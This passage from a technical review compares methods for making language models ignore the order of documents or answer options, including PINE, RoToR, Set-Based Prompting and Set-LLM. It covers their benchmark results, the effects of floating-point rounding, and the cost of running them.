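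The guarantee also requires that no two different documents have the same importance score. When scores tie, the program must sort the documents some other way, and their original order can then affect the result. *RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) found that ties are common. Importance scores computed without positional encoding lie close together, and the 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds many of them to the same value. With 30 documents, only 17.3 of the scores were distinct on average. Breaking ties by the documents' text would restore the guarantee.

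### PINE's results and computing time

Wang and colleagues found PINE especially useful when a model judges answers to reasoning questions. They tested this on RewardBench, a collection of 23 datasets in which a model picks the better of two answers. The table shows accuracy on the reasoning questions, and the "mean" column averages the two columns before it.

| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Mean | Shuffled | PINE |
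|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-1.5-32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Wang and colleagues compare PINE with the shuffled scores and report typical gains of 8 to 10 points. In a shuffled test, the better answer comes first about half of the time, so accuracy should be close to the mean of the two fixed orders. It is puzzling, then, that four of these six models score lower when shuffled than in either fixed order. Measured against the mean, PINE's gain shrinks from 8.1 points to almost nothing for Llama-3-8B and from 8.7 to about 3.5 for Llama-3-70B. Qwen-1.5-110B and Qwen-2.5-72B still gain about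 5 and 6 points, while Qwen-1.5-72B loses 7. On all of RewardBench, both Llama models with PINE score within 0.2 points of the mean.

PINE beats the methods that block attention. With Llama-3-8B, PINE scored 73.4% on the reasoning questions and 66.7% on the whole collection, while parallel context windows scored 56.5% and 61.7%. Blocking attention puts the judge at a disadvantage because it can't compare the two answers until it has read each separately.

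When Llama-3-70B answered questions from retrieved documents, PINE scored 1.2 points above the ordinary model's average with 10 documents and 2.0 points below it with 20. Most of the benefit came from two-way attention between documents. A version that kept this attention but used the original position numbers was only 0.3 points less accurate than PINE on average, and 1.5 points less accurate with 20 documents, but it doesn't guarantee that the output is independent of document order. PINE also raised accuracy on part of R-GSM, the set of reordered maths problems, by 12.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5.3% for a 110-billion-parameter one.

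For a text of n tokens with k documents, PINE's sorting adds on the order of nk log k steps. The measured slowdown was much larger than this step count might suggest. PINE took about twice as long as ordinary use when judging two answers and about eight times as long with 20 documents. It has to compute the extra attention scores as well as sort them, and Wang and colleagues had not optimised their code. It used almost no extra memory.

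When a model judges two answers, a program could query the unmodified model in both orders in the same time that PINE takes. Wang and colleagues tried a method of this kind with Llama-3-8B, and it scored 69.0% on the reasoning questions and 65.9% overall. Both scores are below PINE's, but the reasoning score is also below the model's average across the two orders, so whatever lowered the shuffled scores may have affected it too.

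### The methods side by side

Set-Based Prompting needs slightly less computation than ordinary use because it skips attention between items. It also avoids the problem of tied importance scores because it doesn't use them. But the model can't compare items until it processes the text after them. PINE lets the model compare items earlier but is slower, and rounding can break its guarantee that item order won't affect the output. Both methods keep the order of words within each item.

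Yoon and colleagues tested these methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with RoToR, their own successor to PINE. RoToR sorts the documents once by their text, then rotates that order so that each document comes last for its own tokens. If the sorted order is A, B, C, D, tokens in B attend to the documents in the order C, D, A, B. Tokens after the documents always attend to them in the order A, B, C, D. Only documents with identical text can tie in the sort. In the table, the document columns show the lowest and highest scores across positions of the document containing the answer, and the MMLU column shows the average over 23 reorderings of the options.

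| Method | 10 documents | 20 documents | 30 documents | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 50.2–54.7% | 51.0–54.8% | 51.5–55.6% | 65.5% |
| Parallel context windows | 11.9–12.4% | 3.7–4.0% | 1.8–2.3% | 56.1% |
| Set-Based Prompting | 42.5% | 26.3% | 14.1% | 31.6% |
| PINE | 58.6–59.0% | 55.5–56.2% | 53.7–54.8% | 63.6% |
| RoToR | 61.4–61.6% | 59.6–61.4% | 59.0–59.5% | 62.8% |

Set-Based Prompting gave the same score wherever the answer was, as the proof guarantees, but the score fell by two-thirds when the number of documents rose from 10 to 30. With more documents, more tokens share the same position number, which should lower the score if unfamiliar inputs are the main problem. RoToR did best on documents and took 43% less time than PINE with 30 of them.

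Set-Based Prompting's MMLU score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing and is much worse than McIlroy-Young and colleagues' results suggest. Parallel context windows use nearly the same position numbers and attention mask, yet they scored 24 points higher on MMLU and 30 points lower with 10 documents. Differences in the prompts or the code probably explain much of these gaps, so neither set of scores reliably measures what the technique can do.

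Making a model ignore document order can also discard useful information. With 20 documents, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 72.5% when the answer was in the first document and 56.0% to 58.5% in the other positions tested. With PINE, it scored about 59% in every position tested. If a search engine put the document containing the answer first more than about one time in eight, the model would do better on average without PINE.

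All of these methods need access to the model's internals, so a customer of a closed model can't add them. A person or program also has to mark which parts of the prompt form a set, and marking the wrong part removes order that matters. For example, marking the steps of a recipe as a set would hide their order from the model. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested only prompts with a single set.

Yoon and colleagues handle questions with a fixed option, such as "none of the above", by running both the ordinary model and RoToR and taking the more confident answer, with a small bonus for the ordinary model. The combined system averaged 65.7% on MMLU, compared with 62.8% for RoToR alone, and was about level with the ordinary model. But reversing the options lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points, almost as much as the ordinary model's 3.5 and far more than RoToR's 0.6.

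## Models fine-tuned to read parts of their input as sets

Hiding order from an already trained model often lowers its accuracy, because shared position numbers and blocked attention produce inputs unlike its training data. Fine-tuning can adapt the model to such inputs. In Set-LLM, Egressy and Stühmer modify an existing decoder-only model, then train it on prompts that contain sets.

### Set-LLM in four steps

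The first two steps remove all information about order from the prompt, and the last two restore the part that matters:

1. Remove the sequential position numbers by giving every token position 0.
2. Replace the causal mask on the prompt with a prefix mask, under which every prompt token can attend to every other. Answer tokens still attend only to the prompt and to earlier answer tokens.
3. Add set positions. Ordinary text gets consecutive numbers, but all items in a set start from the same number.
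4. Add a set mask, which blocks attention between different items in the same set.

After step 2, the model treats the whole prompt as a bag of words. Step 3 restores the word order inside each item. If the options start at position 6 and contain six tokens in total, the text after them starts at position 12, whatever order the options are in.

Step 4 is necessary because set positions alone don't show which words belong together. Suppose one prompt contains "Paris is great" and "London is awful", and another contains "Paris is awful" and "London is great". If every statement starts at position 8, both prompts have "Paris" and "London" at 8, "is" twice at 9, and "great" and "awful" at 10. Under the prefix mask, each token attends to all of these, so each word gets the same vector in both prompts. If asked which city the writer prefers, the model then gives the same answer for both. With the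 set mask, "great" attends to "Paris" in the first prompt and to "London" in the second, so the two prompts produce different vectors.

The set mask blocks only direct attention between options. The question and each option can attend to each other, so from the second layer on, information about one option can reach another through the question. Set-Based Prompting prevents this because its causal mask keeps the question from attending to options that come after it.

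### The two theorems

The first theorem is that a Set-LLM attention layer is equivariant to reordering whole items of a set. Let P be the matrix that reorders the tokens to match the new order of the items. If the layer maps input X to output X′, it maps PX to PX′.

The proof follows the one for unmasked attention, since each token keeps its position number. The only extra step is to show that the mask M becomes PMPᵀ. Items move as a whole, so reordering them doesn't change whether two tokens belong to the same item, and each pair keeps its mask entry. The model predicts the next token from a token outside the set, which doesn't move, so the prediction stays the same.

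The second theorem states that on a prompt without sets, Set-LLM reduces to ordinary position numbers with a prefix mask. The original model had a causal mask, so Set-LLM has to adapt to the prefix mask even on plain text.

### Results on five models

Egressy and Stühmer tested five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 10,000 instruction-following examples, then separately on each of four multiple-choice datasets: PIQA (everyday physical tasks), SIQA (social situations), ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. The ordinary models received the same training.

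The table shows accuracy averaged over the four datasets. The adversarial-order column gives worst-case accuracy over all orders, except on CommonsenseQA, where it covers 24 of the 120 orders. The last two columns apply to both random and adversarial order.

| Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning, random order | Ordinary fine-tuning, adversarial order | Majority vote | Set-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
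| Gemma 2B | 73.1% | 59.2% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.7% | 76.8% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.9% | 55.1% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.0% | 70.0% | 80.7% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 75.6% | 85.3% | 85.6% |

Set-LLM beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 20 combinations of model and dataset under adversarial order, and in 18 under random order. It beat the majority vote in 16 combinations, using one call per question instead of k! calls. The largest gap was on ARC-Challenge, where Llama 3.2 1B with ordinary fine-tuning fell from 53.6% to 21.9% under adversarial order, while Set-LLM scored 59.3% in any order.

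### Whether there is a trade-off

Egressy and Stühmer conclude that order-independence requires no trade-off. Their results support this for small models on multiple-choice questions, but the size of Set-LLM's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is less certain. With the answer options in random order, Set-LLM gained 3.7 points with Gemma 2B, 1.0 with Llama 3.1 8B and nothing with Gemma 7B, so the gain may disappear in larger models.

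Part of the gain comes from other changes. With Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge, ordinary fine-tuning scored 56.3%. Switching to the prefix mask but keeping ordinary position numbers raised this to 61.3%, and the full method scored 65.0%. More than half of the improvement came from letting prompt tokens attend to later ones, which does not make a model order-independent. The instruction training also contributed, since without it Set-LLM scored 57.8%, slightly below the majority vote's 58.9%.

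The comparison also lacks a baseline trained on reordered options, although Zong and colleagues found that such training greatly raised worst-case accuracy.

To check whether specialising in one dataset had cost Set-LLM models ability elsewhere, Egressy and Stühmer trained Gemma 2B on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other three. Set-LLM did best in 10 of the 12 cases. After training on ARC-Challenge, for example, it scored 60.6% on SIQA, compared with 54.9% for the ordinary model. This is good evidence that the skill carries over to other multiple-choice questions, but little evidence about writing, conversation or long documents. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Egressy and Stühmer name tasks with several documents as another use.

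Like Set-Based Prompting, the method requires prompts without option labels, so the tests scored the text of each option. An application that needs a letter must match the chosen text to a label afterwards. *Positional Overload* (Kinder, Edman and colleagues, 2025) replaced the letters in MMLU with bullet points and had to drop 6.5% of the questions because their options referred to a label or to the order.

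Other studies that isolate items from one another disagree about the effect on accuracy. Amit (2026), in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, fine-tuned three small models to choose between actions. Blocking attention between the actions and giving them shared positions cut the models' flip rates from 7–18% to about 1% or less, and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 3.1 points. On unfamiliar data, accuracy rose or fell by less than a point. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

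The loss is clearer in ranking. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, trained two models to rank 25 films or books for a user. The order-independent versions scored 2% to 10% lower than ordinary fine-tuning on nDCG@10, which rewards putting relevant items near the top. But their rankings stayed almost identical when the same items were given in a different order. The average Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings, was at least 0.98, compared with 0.74 to 0.89 for ordinary fine-tuning.

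Bito and colleagues point out that a model can't compare items that are isolated from one another, which may explain the loss. If so, the size of the loss should depend on the task. Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues found in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) that scoring candidates in a shared prompt helped with questions that draw on several documents but not with judging whether a passage is relevant. Set-LLM may lose less than these methods because its options can exchange information through the question.

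### Fine-tuning on Set-Based Prompting

Brown and McIlroy kept the design of Set-Based Prompting and fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B on 12,147 MMLU questions in that format. They tested the models on the same MMLU questions and on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, which were not used in training.

The choice of training loss turned out to be decisive. The usual cross-entropy loss raises the probability of the correct answer's text but does not directly penalise a wrong option that scores almost as high. Brown and McIlroy compared it with a margin loss:

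loss = max(0, m − (p − n))

Here p is the average log-probability per token of the correct option, n is that of the highest-scoring wrong option, and the margin m is 1. If p is −1.2 and n is −1.5, the correct option already scores higher, but the loss is still 0.7. The loss is zero only when p exceeds n by at least 1.

Fine-tuning with the margin loss raised accuracy under Set-Based Prompting on all three datasets, while cross-entropy lowered it. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy under Set-Based Prompting after margin training exceeded the share of questions that the model answered correctly in at least one of two orders before fine-tuning. That comparison favours the fine-tuned model because it had also been trained on multiple-choice questions. When tested with Set-Based Prompting, models trained with the margin loss on ordinary prompts improved less than those trained on set-based prompts, so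 part of the improvement comes from learning the format.

It does not show whether a model fine-tuned and tested on ordinary prompts would have done just as well. Kinder and colleagues made this comparison on MMLU with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the same kind of shared positions and blocked attention. Without fine-tuning, the change lowered accuracy by up to 10%. After fine-tuning, models with the change performed about as well as models without it.

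In the same experiment, when the correct answer came first in every training question, the ordinary models learned to pick the first option almost every time, and their accuracy fell to about 25%. The order-independent models were unaffected because they cannot represent which option comes first.

The training in Brown and McIlroy's study did little damage to general language ability. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 12.66 to 12.76 for the base model and fell from 17.04 to 15.36 for the chat version. Brown and McIlroy suggest the fall may mean that the training undid some of the chat model's instruction tuning.

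The benefit did not extend to summaries. Brown and McIlroy split 20-sentence excerpts from company filings into four groups and presented the groups as a set. The summaries were clearly worse than those from ordinary prompts, both before and after fine-tuning. Training on summaries might help, but filings may also be poorly suited to being read as sets, because their sentences often depend on earlier ones.

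### Shared positions for images and text

*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zhang and Qiu, November 2026) applied the same approach to three models that read images, with 3 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers reordered answer options, pairs of images, and image-text demonstrations, and swapped the order of the image and the question.

The first three cases used shared positions with blocked attention. Blocking works badly when the two items are an image and a question, because the model can't use either one while it processes the other. In this case, it lowered average accuracy by 16 points. Letting the image and the question attend to each other recovered 11 of those points. Attention within each item stayed causal.

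To recover more accuracy, Cheng and colleagues used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. The teacher is the original model, reading each question in its original order. The student is the same model with shared positions. Training reduces the difference between their probabilities for the answer options:

loss = Σ p_teacher × ln(p_teacher / p_student)

If the teacher gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the student gives each 0.5, the loss is 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6, or about 0.08. The loss is zero when their probabilities match. The student needs training on only one order, because its structure already accounts for reordering. Training adjusted only small matrices added to the attention layers and used about 1,600 questions, three times each. The loss can be computed without the correct answers, but the researchers used them to select questions and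 choose the final version.

The table shows averages over eight combinations of dataset and reordering. Each cell lists the averages for the original model, the model with shared positions, and the model after distillation, in that order.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.1% → 53.5% → 56.4% | 44.3% → 53.0% → 55.9% | 35.9% → 2.3% → 1.2% |
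| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 66.4% → 69.5% → 72.4% | 56.6% → 68.3% → 71.6% | 25.1% → 3.2% → 2.3% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 66.3% → 67.1% → 69.7% | 58.9% → 66.2% → 69.2% | 19.4% → 2.2% → 1.9% |

Changing the structure removed most of the flips, and distillation then added about 3 points of accuracy to each model. The final Qwen model beat a full majority vote by 5.2 points and the final InternVL model beat it by 4.0, but the final LLaVA model fell 0.5 points short.

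One dataset, made up of 153 questions that compare two books, accounts for much of the gain over the original models. On it, InternVL's accuracy rose from 53% to 80% and Qwen's from 61% to 87%. Without it, InternVL's average accuracy is unchanged, Qwen's is about 3 points higher and LLaVA's is about 2 points lower. Overall, the method makes answers far more stable at roughly the original accuracy, with large gains in a few cases.

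### Why an order-independent model can still flip

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, in which the order of addition makes no difference. Computers round after each step. Between 1 and 2, the 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only numbers about 0.0078 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with three numbers:

| Order of addition | First sum, rounded | Final sum, rounded |
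|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0078 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the two small numbers are added to each other first, and their sum is large enough to round the total up. In the second, each is added separately and lost to rounding. With 32-bit numbers, both orders give the same result here. But 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 give slightly different 32-bit sums in different orders, so higher precision reduces the problem but does not remove it.

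Attention adds up the values of many tokens, usually in an order that depends on where they are stored. Reordering the options therefore changes the order of addition, which can change the rounding, even when the position numbers and the mask treat every option alike. These small differences grow or shrink through the layers, and they change the answer only when two candidates are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues report a model that gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another run with the same prompt.

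Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation by giving LLaVA 75 questions with the options in all 24 orders and measuring how many answers changed. In the last column, the software always adds the options in an order fixed by their content.

| Version | 16-bit | 32-bit | 16-bit, fixed order of addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.7% | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| Shared positions and blocked attention | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

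Rounding explains all the flips that remained after the change of structure, and almost none of the original model's.

Models that write out long chains of reasoning could be affected more, because one different token can change everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on identical maths prompts with different chips and batch sizes. Over 90% of its responses diverged in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit. The studies of set-reading models mostly tested them by scoring given options, so they don't show how often reordering the input would make long answers diverge.

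Sorting the options before building the prompt would fix the order of addition, if the serving software is otherwise deterministic. Sorting would also make an ordinary model order-independent, but that model could still favour certain positions in the sorted list. A set-reading model favours no position, so if an item were renamed and moved up the list, its new position would change only the rounding.

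### What it costs to train and run

Fine-tuning a small model takes little compute. For Gemma 2B on one Nvidia H200 chip, Set-LLM took about 1.7 hours of instruction training and 1.4 hours of fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge. Gemma 7B took about 2.8 and 2.2 hours. Ordinary fine-tuning took almost exactly as long and used about the same memory. A developer has to repeat this training for each new base model. None of these studies fine-tuned a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

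Set-LLM's structure adds little running time. Gemma 2B needed 365 seconds to answer the ARC-Challenge test questions as Set-LLM, 358 as an ordinary model and 8,621 with a full majority vote. These runs all used 32-bit precision, so the comparison leaves out the effect of moving up from 16 bits, which Yuan and colleagues say doubles both memory and running time. When a model judges two answers, one 32-bit call therefore takes about as long as two 16-bit calls, one for each order.

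Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation and is nearly as consistent.

Choosing 32-bit precision in the settings may not be enough to stop outputs from varying. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) warns that modern Nvidia chips often round the inputs of nominally 32-bit multiplications to a shorter format unless the operator switches this off. Many 16-bit programs already add intermediate results in 32 bits, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), and their outputs still vary.

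Results can also vary when a busy service processes several requests together. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the batch size can change how the chip groups its additions. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that some serving software now includes routines that avoid this. These routines give identical requests the same result, but they don't by themselves put reordered options back into the same order.

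Blocked attention should save time, but Amit did not demonstrate this because the tests used standard attention code, which handles the full table of scores. A faster version would need code written for this pattern of blocks.

The effect on caching depends on the mask. Servers save time by storing the keys and values of text they have already processed, such as long instructions that begin every prompt. With blocked causal attention, an item's keys and values depend only on the item and the text before the set, so a server could reuse them in any order and alongside any other items. Set-LLM's prefix mask prevents this reuse because every prompt token outside the set can attend to the whole prompt. Changing one item therefore changes the stored values for the instructions too, and the server has to process the entire prompt again. Egressy and Stühmer's timings don't include this extra processing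 time, which would matter most for long prompts that share the same beginning.

Encoding each candidate entirely separately from the question would allow even more reuse. Amit's version of that design was exactly order-independent but reached only 65.7% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for the version with blocked attention. Part of that gap arose because the separate-encoding version was trained with most of the model frozen.

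The serving software also has to accept custom position numbers and masks. Qwen2.5-VL, which reads images as well as text, gives each image token three coordinates instead of one position number, so Cheng and colleagues had to shift all three together to keep the layout of the image intact.
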